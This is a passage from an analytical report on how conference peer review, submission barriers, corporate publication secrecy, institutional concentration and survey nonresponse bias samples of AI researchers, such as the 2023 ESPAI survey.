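Papers on new topics tend to be accepted more often. Xu and colleagues list ten fast-growing topics, such as test-time scaling, in which a model uses more computation when it answers a question. These topics had an average acceptance rate of 40.5% in 2025 and 32.5% in 2026. For ten established topics with little or no growth, such as graph neural networks and active learning, the averages were 27.5% and 24.6%. The gap shrank from 13 percentage points to 8 as more people moved into the fast-growing topics. Some of the gap may come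 from choosing the topics in hindsight, because topics with strong early papers are the ones that grow.

If people who work on the newest language-model methods expect faster progress than people who work on older ones, this preference would bias a survey of conference authors towards shorter forecasts. It would probably affect answers about data sharing much less.

### Who submits in the first place

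Reviewers can choose only from submitted papers, and some researchers can submit more easily than others. There is less evidence about these differences than about peer review, because conferences publish detailed records of submissions, but no one records the papers that researchers never submit.

Travel is one barrier to publishing at conferences. Chen and colleagues point out that most AI conferences require authors to attend in person if their paper is accepted, which takes time and money for flights and visas and discourages people in underrepresented regions. Their map of first authors at NeurIPS 2024 shows clusters in Asia, Europe and the Americas. These clusters fit their argument, but they could also exist because most AI research happens in those places.

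Conferences usually don't strictly require authors to attend. AISTATS, a smaller conference on AI and statistics, expects at least one author of each paper to present in Montreal but allows exceptions for visa problems, according to its 2027 *Call for Papers*. A team of eight with members in three countries can nearly always send someone, while a student working alone in a country with poor visa access may not submit at all. Travel rules therefore probably cause samples to overrepresent large, international and well-funded teams.

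Remote attendance lowers the barrier to taking part. NeurIPS 2022 had 15,530 registrations, of which 5,970 were virtual, according to its fact sheet. MacroPolo suggests that this hybrid format may have reduced the bias caused by the conference's location. Holding the 2026 meeting on three continents should also help, although authors still have to travel to one of the host cities.

Language is another barrier, because the major conferences publish in English and reviewers grade presentation. Before the deadline for its 2027 meeting, ICLR offered authors free feedback from a Google AI tool, including feedback on the clarity of their English. In an earlier trial at a theoretical computer science conference, 85% of respondents said the tool had made their papers clearer. That figure comes from volunteers who answered a survey, and it doesn't show whether the tool helped non-native speakers more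 than others.

Automated reference checks can penalise researchers for citing work in their own language if nobody reviews the results. For the 2026 meeting, the ICLR organisers used software to search submissions for references to papers that do not exist. It wrongly flagged some references to real papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. At least three people checked every flagged submission before the organisers decided whether to reject it, which should have caught most of these errors.

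Huang cites David Tran and colleagues, who analysed ICLR papers from 2017 to 2020 and found lower scores and acceptance rates for women. They also found that area chairs favoured papers from prestigious institutions. ICLR received only a small fraction of today's submissions in those years, so these results are weak evidence about the size of either gap now.

Anonymous review should limit such biases but does not remove them. Many authors post their papers online before review begins, so reviewers can look up who wrote them. MacroPolo notes that the senior area chairs and programme chairs at NeurIPS can see authors' names and make the final decisions on borderline papers.

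Computing resources probably also affect who gets published, though their effect is harder to isolate because submission records do not show how much hardware each team had. Reviewers often ask for more experiments. A company team may be able to run them overnight, while a small university group may have to wait for time on a shared cluster or skip them. In the feedback programme at ICML 2026, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said that the AI tool's comments had led them to run new experiments. Such comments are most useful to teams with enough hardware to act on them.

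The barrier also depends on the subfield, because a researcher without much computing power can still prove theorems or analyse existing models. Conference samples therefore probably underrepresent researchers who want to train large models but cannot, and who may hold different opinions about how much progress depends on scale.

The newest barrier is a requirement to review. Since October 2026, ACL Rolling Review, a shared review system for language processing conferences, has required each submission to come with a qualified person who will review or chair (*ACL sustainable reviewing policy*, 2026). Submissions without one enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity. The lottery is random, but those who have to enter it are mostly newcomers and teams without an experienced colleague. ICLR's 2027 limit of one submission for authors without an eligible reviewer works similarly.

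Such rules may be necessary because, according to the organisers, submissions are growing far faster than the number of reviewers. The rules also make the listed authors, as a group, more senior than the people doing the research.

### Research that companies do not publish

The filters so far reduce a person's chance of appearing, but secrecy can reduce it to zero, which is worse because weighting can't correct for it. An author with a 7% chance of inclusion can be weighted to count as 14.3 people, but someone with no chance never appears in the sample.

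Google DeepMind is the clearest documented case of a company restricting publication. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* interviewed seven current and former DeepMind scientists and reported that the company had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) describes stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which quotes the *Financial Times*, the company imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the transformer paper, the 2017 Google paper behind today's language models.

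An embargo delays a paper and can also make it harder to publish. AI research moves so quickly that after six months someone else may have published the same idea, and reviewers may no longer consider it new.

The policy also affects some researchers far more than others. Someone who writes four papers a year, one of them strategic, will still appear on conference lists because of the other three, while a colleague who works only on the company's main models may not appear on them at all. Conference samples therefore include DeepMind researchers, but probably too few of those closest to its most advanced systems.

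At NeurIPS 2022, a DeepMind team won an outstanding paper award for working out how to divide a training budget between model size and data, a result directly useful to every competitor. A similar finding today would be an obvious candidate for the embargo.

OpenAI limited its disclosures earlier, in March 2023, when it posted its GPT-4 technical report online without details of the model's size, training data or hardware, citing both competition and safety. Such reports contain a lot of research and sometimes name hundreds of contributors, but a sampling frame made from conference papers excludes them.

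Anthropic also publishes much of its work through its own channels. It posted its recent papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, in a public online repository. Its researchers can still submit such papers to conferences later, but they have less reason to spend months on peer review because the company can reach its audience without it.

Some findings do not appear in any form. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

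The motive here was public security, since a full paper could help attackers. The effect on a NeurIPS author list is small, because work of this kind would normally go to a cryptography conference. But the case shows that important AI research can go without a paper, and that companies decide whether to publish each result separately. Anthropic published its lattice papers and withheld the other findings within about a week, so a company's publication list can look substantial while leaving out its most sensitive work.

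Many company researchers still submit papers to the major conferences. DeepMind still releases numerous papers, according to the news summary *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls*, and many of its projects have little to do with generative AI.

Several Chinese laboratories have been notably open about their research. Alibaba's Qwen team won one of the best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025 for a study of the attention mechanism in language models. The award committee praised the team for sharing results that required industrial-scale computing at a time when others were sharing less. The same year, DeepSeek published a paper in *Nature* on how it trained its R1 reasoning model. That paper would count in a database of journal articles but not in a list of conference authors.

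If American companies hold back their most advanced work and Chinese companies publish theirs, conference samples will overstate China's share of frontier research in industry. No one can measure the size of this effect from publications alone, because the withheld work does not appear in them.

### What AI-written submissions have changed

AI tools have made papers much easier to write, and all the major conferences are now struggling with the number they receive. Hiemstra (2026) put submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, more than the conference had received in all its earlier years combined. By early November, 40,458 submissions had public reviews, more than twice as many as the year before. The rest were probably unfinished, desk-rejected or withdrawn early.

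Arbuzov and colleagues calculate that ICLR would have had about 14,000 fewer papers to review if submissions had kept growing as they did from 2023 to 2025. They mention AI writing tools as a common explanation for the extra submissions but could not test it.

The extra submissions made selection noisier, mainly because the conference coped by collecting fewer reviews per paper (an average of 3.1, down from about 3.9 the year before) and giving reviewers four possible scores instead of six. In the simulations, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality fell from 63.9% to 58.5%, and these two changes explain 4.7 of those 5.4 points. The result is a forecast from early scores, because ICLR has not yet made its final decisions for 2027.

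AI tools also strengthen the advantage of people who submit many papers. At a 25% acceptance rate, someone who uses them to write ten papers instead of two raises the chance of at least one acceptance from 44% to 94%, provided that the papers are as good as before. Submission limits barely change this. An author who submits the 20 papers ICLR allows has a 99.7% chance of getting at least one in. Such a limit protects reviewers from the most extreme cases, but it does little to make the author list more representative.

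Poor AI-written papers are much less likely to be published, and reviewers stop many of them. An editor at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) selected ten submissions headed for desk rejection and invited their authors to discuss the work. Most could not answer basic or technical questions about their own papers. The ten submissions were suspicious cases, not a random sample.

The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes how GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, investigated papers that NeurIPS had accepted. A fake citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers checked every line, but it doesn't prove that the research is false, since an author may have used AI only to format the bibliography. The more serious possibility for surveys is that some named authors did little of the research and know little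 about it. Authorship would then be weaker evidence of expertise than it was when writing a paper took months.

ACL Rolling Review received roughly 17,000 submissions in May 2026, and 38% came from authors with no available publication record. The organisers also report outright spam, but a missing record is normal for a student's first paper. A rule that screens out unknown authors will remove students' first papers along with the spam.

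The same tools can widen access by helping people who write poor English and by giving researchers without experienced colleagues some of the criticism a good supervisor would offer. Conferences have responded differently to this trade-off. For its 2026 position paper track, which is for arguments about the field, NeurIPS required papers to be substantially human-written. ICLR allowed authors to use AI as long as they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

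Reviewers use AI too, but so far this seems to have had little effect on which papers are accepted. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 in which some reviewers were allowed to use language models in limited ways and others were banned from using them. The policy had almost no effect on scores or final decisions, although reviews were 5.5–7% longer when language models were allowed. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted to using a language model anyway, which would make any real effect look smaller.

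## How concentrated publication is among companies and universities

Money, hardware and experienced colleagues help researchers publish, so large companies and famous universities have an advantage at the major conferences. They look more or less dominant depending on what analysts count. Companies train nearly all of the largest AI models and write many of the most cited papers, but universities produce most of the conference papers.

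### Three measures of concentration

**Concentration** is the degree to which a few institutions account for most papers, authors or citations. The simplest measure is the combined share of the top k institutions, such as the top 5 or 20. It doesn't show how that share is divided among them, or how the rest is distributed among institutions below the cut-off.

The **Herfindahl index** uses every institution's share. It adds up the squares of the shares, which gives large institutions extra weight:

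H = s₁² + s₂² + ... + sₙ²

The index H is 1/n if n institutions publish equally, and 1 if one institution publishes everything. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equally publishing institutions that would produce the same H.

The **Gini coefficient** measures inequality by comparing every institution's output with every other's:

G = sum of the differences between all pairs ÷ (n² × average output)

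It is 0 when all institutions publish equally and close to 1 when one institution among many publishes everything.

Suppose five institutions publish 40, 30, 10, 10 and 10 papers, with no joint papers. The top two have 70% of the papers. H is 0.4² + 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.28, the same as if about 3.6 institutions had equal shares, and the Gini coefficient is 0.32. Now add five universities that submitted papers but had none accepted. The top-two share and H stay the same, but the Gini rises to 0.66. Lists of published papers leave out institutions that have none, so a Gini based on them understates the inequality among all institutions that try to publish. The Gini also doesn't reflect how few institutions there are. If two companies each published half of all papers, it would be 0, while H would be 0.5.

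### Full and fractional counting

Many papers have authors at several institutions, so analysts need a rule for dividing the credit. **Full counting** credits every institution on a paper with a whole paper. **Fractional counting** divides one paper among them. A common version gives each author an equal part and splits that part between the author's employers:

Credit to an employer for one author = (1 ÷ number of authors) × (1 ÷ number of that author's employers)

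Here is how the two rules treat five imaginary papers:

| Paper | Authors, in order | Company credit, full | Company credit, fractional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three at a university | 0 | 0 |
| B | One at a university, one at a company | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | Three at a university, one at a company | 1 | 0.25 |
| D | Two at a company | 1 | 1 |
| E | One at a university, one with posts at both | 1 | 0.25 |
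| Total | | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Companies took part in 80% of the papers and supplied 40% of the authorship, so both totals are correct. Full counting also credits universities with four of the five papers, so the two shares add up to 160%. Subtracting the companies' 80% from 100% would therefore give universities 20% instead of their actual 80%.

Companies' share also changes under other counting rules. If only the first author counts, their share is 20%, because only paper D has a first author from a company. If each paper's credit is split equally among its institutions, regardless of how many authors each institution has, companies' share is 50%. If every link between an author and an employer counts, companies have 5 of the 14 links, or 36%.

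Full counting can also distort comparisons between years, because growing teams can raise the share of papers "involving industry" even when the share of authors who work at companies hasn't risen. Suppose 20% of authors work at companies and teams form at random. The chance that a paper has at least one company author is 49% for a team of three and 67% for a team of five. Real teams don't form at random, so the effect is weaker in practice.

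### Joint appointments, interns and the definition of a company

Joint appointments are common among well-known researchers. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, give the example of Yann LeCun, who then worked for both New York University and Facebook. If LeCun wrote a paper with one Google employee, their fractional rule would credit the university with a quarter of the paper and the two companies together with three-quarters. Full counting would credit each sector with a whole paper. Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, report that a growing number of NeurIPS authors have two affiliations, and that many leading authors combine an academic post with one at a major AI lab.

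Internships are harder to classify. A doctoral student who does the work for a paper during a summer internship may list the company, the university or both, and an affiliation line does not show whether someone is an intern or a permanent employee. If one of paper A's three authors were an intern who listed only the company, the company share of the five papers would rise from 80% to 100% under full counting and from 40% to 47% under fractional counting. In a survey about employers, the same student might well count as an academic.

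Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, found that 60% of AI preprints with a company author also had an author at an educational institution. Analysts can classify these papers as industrial, academic or joint, and this choice matters more than almost any other in this literature.

Researchers who measure concentration must also decide which organisations belong to which sector. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (2023) puts government bodies and research facilities in "academia" along with universities. Its list of 17 "Big Tech" companies is based on stock market value, which excludes privately owned companies such as OpenAI and Huawei. Ahmed and Wahed count DeepMind as part of Google, whereas Klinger and colleagues treat them separately. Counting two institutions as one always raises the Herfindahl index, because the square of a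 sum is larger than the sum of the squares.

Missing affiliation data can also create a false trend in companies' share of papers. Jahn, in *scholcomm analytics*, notes that users of the OpenAlex database reported fewer recorded affiliations after a new version came out in November 2025. A difference in companies' share before and after that date could therefore come from the database rather than the field.

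### How the company share grew

Ahmed and Wahed studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. Ten of the conferences were about AI, including NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI. The researchers wanted to know what happened after 2012, when a deep learning system trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won ImageNet, an image recognition contest. The win quickly popularised deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks.

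A simple before-and-after comparison would also pick up changes that affected all of computer science. Ahmed and Wahed therefore used the 47 other conferences to estimate how many papers each group of institutions would have published at the AI conferences if the breakthrough had not happened. They chose the weights so that the estimate matched the AI conferences before 2012, then compared it with what happened afterwards. The results are in papers per conference per year:

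| Group | Full counting | Fractional counting |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | +46.6 | +26.0 |
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 | +22.1 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 | +18.3 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (not significant) | −6.1 |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (not significant) | −6.2 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 | −11.9 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 | −7.1 |

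The counting rule almost halves the gain for companies and more than halves it for top universities. It also changes the result for universities ranked 51–200 from no clear effect to a loss, probably because these universities still appeared on many papers but supplied a smaller part of each team.

Most of the companies' gain came from papers written with universities. These rose by 41 per conference per year, while papers by companies alone rose by 8. About 26 of the 41 involved a top-50 university, so the gains of companies and of elite universities are largely the same papers.

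Ahmed and Wahed repeated the analysis on software engineering conferences, which deep learning had barely touched, and also ran it as if the breakthrough had happened in 2009. Neither test showed an effect. This is good evidence that something changed at AI conferences around 2012, but weaker evidence that unequal access to computing power was the cause, because companies also had valuable data and were hiring professors away from universities. The losses are relative to an estimate, so a university with a negative figure may still have published more papers than before.

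The longest series on company participation comes from a follow-up study that Ahmed, Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023, which MIT IDE introduces in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. Some of the rise probably reflects larger teams, because under full counting one industry co-author is enough for a paper to be included.

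The figure is lower for preprints. Klinger and colleagues analysed AI papers posted on arXiv up to August 2020 and gave each type of organisation one credit for every paper it took part in. Companies received about 10% of the credits, ten times their share in arXiv's other subjects. The 15 most active companies appeared on around a quarter of AI preprints between 2015 and 2019, and on just under a fifth in early 2020. Their share fell because other organisations were publishing more, not because these companies were publishing less.

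### Institutions at the 2025 and 2026 conferences

Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist in Seattle, counted the affiliations on more than 5,000 papers accepted at ICLR 2026, and his chart of the results spread widely on social media that spring. Universities in mainland China took the top four places, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Tsinghua University came first with 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

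The chart used full counting, which gives Tsinghua 6.2% of the conference's 5,355 papers. Lopushanskyy also ranked institutions by first author, and Tsinghua still came first, but with 174 papers, or 3.2%. That ranking credited nearly half of the papers with Tsinghua's name on them to another institution.

Mainland China had about 44% of the total for the top 50 institutions, and the United States had 32%. When Lopushanskyy divided each paper among its institutions, China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%. The two pairs of figures may not be directly comparable, because the first covers only the top 50 institutions and the second seems to cover all of them. China's 12-point lead may have disappeared because Chinese papers list more institutions each, because the United States has more contributors outside the top 50, or both. The published percentages aren't enough to tell which.

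Full counts can be confusing. *ICLR 2026 by the Numbers*, reposted by Data Party THU, puts the number of papers from Chinese institutions at 5,000, which would be 93% of the conference. The figure must be a total of institutional credits, in which a paper by three Chinese universities counts three times. The same article attributes 40.5% of oral papers to American institutions and 28.8% to Chinese ones. The United States may do better among the papers that reviewers like most, though the 2021 NeurIPS experiment suggests that reviewers rarely agree on which papers those are.

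ICLR is not very concentrated by institution. Data Party THU counted 1,228 papers from the five largest contributors, all Chinese. That is at most 23% of the conference, and less if they wrote some of those papers together. No institution's fractional share can be higher than Tsinghua's 6.2%, and the Herfindahl index can never exceed the largest share, so the index is at most 0.062, the level of a field with about 16 equal institutions. ICLR is more concentrated by country. China and the United States alone contribute 0.16 to the index (0.281² + 0.283²), so the conference is at least as concentrated as a field of about six equal countries.

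Companies had a substantial presence in the ICLR ranking, though they did not lead it. The Star describes Chinese and American technology companies as nearly level, with Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent close to Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Google. Counting only American companies would therefore miss a large part of industry's output.

Praas and colleagues analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, counting each affiliation once per paper. Chinese and American institutions accounted for a substantial part of the total, with Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the main hubs. The University of Illinois, which is near the top of the American ranking, reports almost 100 papers by its language-processing researchers, but these make up only just under 2% of the conference (Altmyer, 2026, *Illinois AI research among the top five most-published at NeurIPS 2025*).

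Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists 859 entries for Tsinghua among 5,275 accepted papers. The tally almost certainly counts authors rather than papers, so a paper with three people from Tsinghua adds three entries. If it counted papers, Tsinghua would have been involved in 16% of those accepted, more than twice its share at ICLR a few months later.

A longer series covers all three conferences, but its quality is uneven. Lodha (2025), in *ML Publication Trends*, used a language model to sort 12,887 different affiliation descriptions from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR papers up to 2024, then counted the links between authors and institutions. The 20 institutions with the most links over the whole period held roughly 35% to just over 50% of each year's links. Their share seems to have peaked between 2016 and 2020 and may have fallen slightly since. Each year's own top 20 would have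 held at least as large a share.

Seventeen of the 20 are universities. The other three are Microsoft, Facebook and Google, which ranks first. Companies account for 25.3% of the links at ICLR, 23.5% at ICML and 21.3% at NeurIPS. Lodha also puts the industry share at 30–35% in the latest years, which looks a little high because those years are the largest and should count most in the averages. The write-up has other slips, such as a total number of author links smaller than the number of papers, so its figures should be treated as approximate.

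The top institutions also change over time. Only 11 of the top 20 in 2010–2015 were still in the top 20 in 2019–2023. Tsinghua, Peking University and Amazon were among those that joined, and Duke, Columbia and Toronto were among those that dropped out. If the top institutions change, a survey of a conference's authors would reach different people even if the conference stayed equally concentrated.

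### Papers, citations, computing power and models

People who say that companies dominate AI research often switch between claims about papers, citations, computing power and leading models. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

| What analysts count | Share involving companies | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers at leading AI conferences | 38% | 2020 | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
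| Highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers | 55% | 2018–2019 | Birhane and colleagues |
| Best results on 20 AI benchmarks | 91% | since 2020 | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |
| The ten largest AI models | 96% | 2021 | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson |

The second row comes from *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), which studied 100 of the most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, some from 2008–2009 and the rest from 2018–2019. The share with a company author rose from 24% to 55% over that decade. Among all papers in 2019, the share was 30% at ICML and 35% at NeurIPS. Someone who knows the field mainly through its most cited papers will therefore overestimate how many papers have company authors.

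Klinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in preprints. Papers with a company author had an average of 26 citations, compared with 14 for the rest. After adjusting for the paper's age, topic and number of contributors, they found that company papers still received about twice as many. Part of the advantage may have little to do with research quality, since people who use a company's popular model or software library tend to cite it.

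Citations to company papers are also concentrated. According to *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, Big Tech companies had 38% of company papers but 57% of the citations to company papers, or about 2.2 times as many citations per paper as other companies. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), Google has over 74,000 citations, compared with around 20,000 for Oxford and 16,000 for Stanford. In the same data, most of the leading Chinese universities drop out of the top ten when institutions are ranked by citations instead of papers.

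That may have changed. China has overtaken the United States in AI papers, citations and patent filings, according to The Star's report on the 2026 edition of Stanford's AI Index, while the United States still leads in frontier models and private investment. These national totals do not show how citations divide between companies and universities, but they suggest that citation rankings from several years ago may be out of date.

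Companies are most dominant in computing power and models. According to *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), industry carried out almost all of the training runs that used the most computing power. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that in image classification, the average industry model in 2021 was 29 times larger than the average academic one. They used model size as a stand-in for both computing power and capability, so this figure does not provide independent evidence for each. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* warns that if only a few organizations control the most advanced models, the usual harms of monopoly could follow, including less competition in research.

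Universities, by contrast, have the most papers and authors at the major conferences. In 2018–2019, 81% of the highly cited papers in Birhane's sample had ties to a university, and 79% had ties to a company. Across the whole sample, 80% of the papers with university affiliations came from institutions in the world's top 50.

The company figure of 79% is higher than the 55% in the table because it includes funding. A professor with a Google grant and no Google affiliation counts as purely academic in most studies. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) criticises using affiliations to measure influence. It cites earlier work in which 59% of journal papers on the ethics and social effects of AI had an author with financial ties to Big Tech. Funding can strongly affect which topics researchers choose, but it does not make a professor an industry researcher, so studies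 should report funding and affiliation separately.

### Does concentration make a sample unrepresentative?

A representative sample of a concentrated field should itself be concentrated. If one company employs 40% of a field's researchers, then about 40% of the people in a good sample will work there. A sample with ten institutions at 10% each would look more balanced, but it would show that company at a quarter of its true size. The fault lies in any difference between the sample's shares and the field's:

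Representation ratio = institution's share of the sample ÷ institution's share of the field

A ratio of 1 means that the sample accurately reflects the institution's size, whatever that size is. The concentration measures cannot show whether it does, because they describe only the sample.

In 2019, companies appeared on 30–35% of ICML and NeurIPS papers, while the 15 most active companies appeared on about 25% of AI preprints. Counting other companies would raise the preprint figure, so the gap was at most about 10 points and possibly close to zero. If the field means everyone who posts AI papers, companies' share of conference papers was not far from their share of the field. However, this comparison is a lenient test because most conference papers are also on arXiv, so the two samples overlap.

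The answer changes if "the field" means people who do AI research. Suppose 600 researchers at companies write an average of 0.2 conference papers a year, 400 at universities write 0.8, and each paper has one author. The companies then produce 120 of the 440 papers, or 27%, although they employ 60% of the researchers. A random sample of these papers would accurately reflect the companies' share of publications but understate their share of researchers by about 33 points.

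Companies can therefore account for a larger share of conference papers than of preprints, while their researchers make up a smaller share of conference authors than of the workforce. Critics who say industry dominates conferences and critics who say surveys of conference authors miss industry may both be right.

The same question applies to the lower-ranked universities that lost ground in Ahmed and Wahed's study. The conferences reflect a real change in the field if researchers at these universities stopped doing AI research because they could not afford the hardware, but underrepresent them if they kept working and published in smaller venues. The study covers only prestigious conferences, so its data do not show which happened.

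COMET (2026), a research metadata project, has released open data on author affiliations for all of arXiv up to December 2025. Analysts could use it to better compare preprints with conference papers by applying the same counting rule to both, though the comparison would still leave out researchers who never publish.

Even when a sample is accurate, concentration creates a risk by making it depend on the decisions of a few institutions. Google has about 13% of the American links in Lodha's data. If Google withheld half of its papers, its share would fall to 7%, and a survey based on the remaining papers would miss many of Google's researchers. No single institution's publication policy could have that effect in a field of small institutions.

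### Does concentration narrow research?

Concentration may also change the field itself. Companies have the most computing power, so they have reason to favour methods that need a lot of it. Other researchers may then adopt these methods because they do best on benchmarks and attract citations, collaborators and jobs. Alternatives would receive less attention and fall further behind. Conference papers would still represent the field accurately, but the field would be exploring fewer ideas than it could.

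Klinger and colleagues give three reasons to care whether AI research relies on one approach. That approach could turn out to have serious flaws. Some uses, such as medicine, may need methods that work with less data or are easier to inspect. New ideas often combine old ones, and deep learning itself depended on ideas that had been out of favour for decades.

They tested for narrowing by using software to sort the words in AI abstracts into several hundred topics and measuring how evenly the papers were spread among them. One measure was the Herfindahl index, applied to topics instead of institutions. Topic diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from about 2017, with some signs of a decline. In equal-sized samples, papers with a company author were less diverse on every measure.

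Companies also published relatively more on recommendation systems, advertising and the efficient use of graphics chips, and relatively less on medical uses and on law and ethics. This is probably the most useful finding for anyone who uses conference papers to describe the field, because a sample with too many company papers will also have too many papers on the topics they favor.

The evidence that companies caused the field to narrow is much weaker, as Klinger and colleagues acknowledge. Their study is descriptive, and companies wrote too small a share of the preprints, with too little growth in the later years, for their own papers to explain much of the levelling-off. Any large effect would have to come through their influence on others. When Klinger and colleagues compared individual organisations and adjusted for the number of papers, only 5 of their 18 estimates showed a clear difference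 between companies and other institutions. Some of the narrowest research profiles belonged to MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Stanford. These universities work closely with companies, which fits the idea that companies narrowed the field, but they may just be large, competitive places where everyone wants to work on the most promising methods.

Another reply is that focus can be good for a field. Klinger and colleagues concede that some diversity may come from inertia, or from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods. Deep learning's success since their data ended in 2020 strengthens this reply, because much of the research that looked narrow then was on methods that worked. But nobody knows what the neglected approaches would have produced with similar resources.

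Companies also make research cheaper for other people. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who are worried about industry's influence, point out that academics widely use PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software libraries from Facebook and Google. Klinger and colleagues found that company papers were more likely to deal with code and mention GitHub, a site for sharing it. Such tools let small groups do work they could not otherwise afford, but also steer those groups towards research that the tools support.

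Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field's values also favour organisations that already have power. They read their 100 papers sentence by sentence and recorded what the authors presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%. Efficiency usually meant the ability to build something larger, and only 15% of the papers citing it as a value also cited needing few resources. Two-thirds of the papers did not mention any societal need, and 98% did not mention possible harms.

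The careful reading makes this good evidence of what influential papers emphasised, but weaker evidence that companies are responsible, because the percentages combine papers with and without company authors, and academics may value performance just as much. Highly cited papers are a poor guide to ordinary ones. Readers can also infer little about authors' private opinions from papers that don't mention harms, since conference papers are short and reviewers in the years covered rarely expected a discussion of risks. NeurIPS has since introduced statements on broader impact, and in 2025 it added a track for position papers, so newer papers would probably mention harms more often even if their authors' views had not changed.

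## Who answers a survey of conference authors

The filters described so far all act before a survey goes out. The survey adds another, because most conference authors who receive an invitation ignore it. The 2023 ESPAI is the best case for studying this step, since its organisers published their recruitment methods and looked up a sample of the people who never replied.

### From 21,800 names to 2,778 respondents

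Grace and colleagues searched for an email address for everyone on their list of 2022 authors, first in the papers and then elsewhere. They lost people at every stage:

| Stage | People | Share of names |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected | about 21,800 | 100% |
| Email address found | 20,066 | 92% |
| Address worked | 18,459 | 85% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 15% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 12.7% |
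| Finished | 2,650 | 12.2% |

The usually quoted response rate of 15% is 2,778 respondents out of 18,459 working addresses. Counting only people who finished lowers it to 14.4%. The gap was larger in 2022, when the team invited a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML. That year, 738 of those invited (17%) answered at least one question, but only 536 (about 12%) finished.

AI Impacts, the research group that runs ESPAI, ran a pilot before deciding to pay participants, according to its online documentation, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The team put the addresses in random order and sent invitations on 11 October 2023, offering $50 to the first 1,003 and nothing to the next 1,003. Grace and colleagues report that the paid group responded at a "substantially higher" rate but do not give the two figures. The team then offered $50 to everyone, including the unpaid group.

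The other 18,060 people received their invitations on 15 October and got four reminders before the survey closed on 24 October. Respondents could take the money as a gift card, a prepaid card or a donation to charity, though in some countries they could only choose the donation. The team estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the payment works out at nearly $190 an hour. That rate is more tempting for a doctoral student than for a senior engineer at a frontier company.

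The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, but it named some of the organisers and their affiliations and linked to earlier ESPAI surveys, so recipients could find out more.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Katja Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, posted in October 2025, that the results were "coming soon", but none appear to have come out since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, still relied on the 2023 edition. The best evidence about who answers ESPAI is therefore three years old.

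### Which groups replied less often

To look for participation bias, Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. They used public information to make a best guess at each person's gender, region, sector, citation count and PhD start year.

They report the differences in two ways. For industry researchers and women, they compare a group's share of respondents with its share of non-respondents. For highly cited authors and people in Asia, they compare the group's response rate with the overall rate. A short formula converts the first kind of figure into the second:

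Group's response rate ÷ overall rate = k ÷ (r × k + 1 − r)

Here k is the group's share of respondents divided by its share of non-respondents, and r is the overall response rate. For industry, k is 0.61 and r is 0.15, which gives 0.65.

| Group | Figure in the paper | Implied response rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | – | 15% |
| Industry researchers | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | about 10% |
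| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | about 10% |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% as likely to respond as the base rate | about 10% |
| People in Asia | 84% as likely to respond as the base rate | about 13% |

In their abstract, Grace and colleagues say that "most groups responded at similar rates". This may be true if they counted every region and every cohort of PhD students as a group, but it makes the sample sound more representative than it is. Respondents and non-respondents differed on four of the five characteristics they checked. If industry researchers made up 30% of the non-respondents, about 10% of them replied, compared with 17% of everyone else. The sample has about a third fewer industry researchers than it should.

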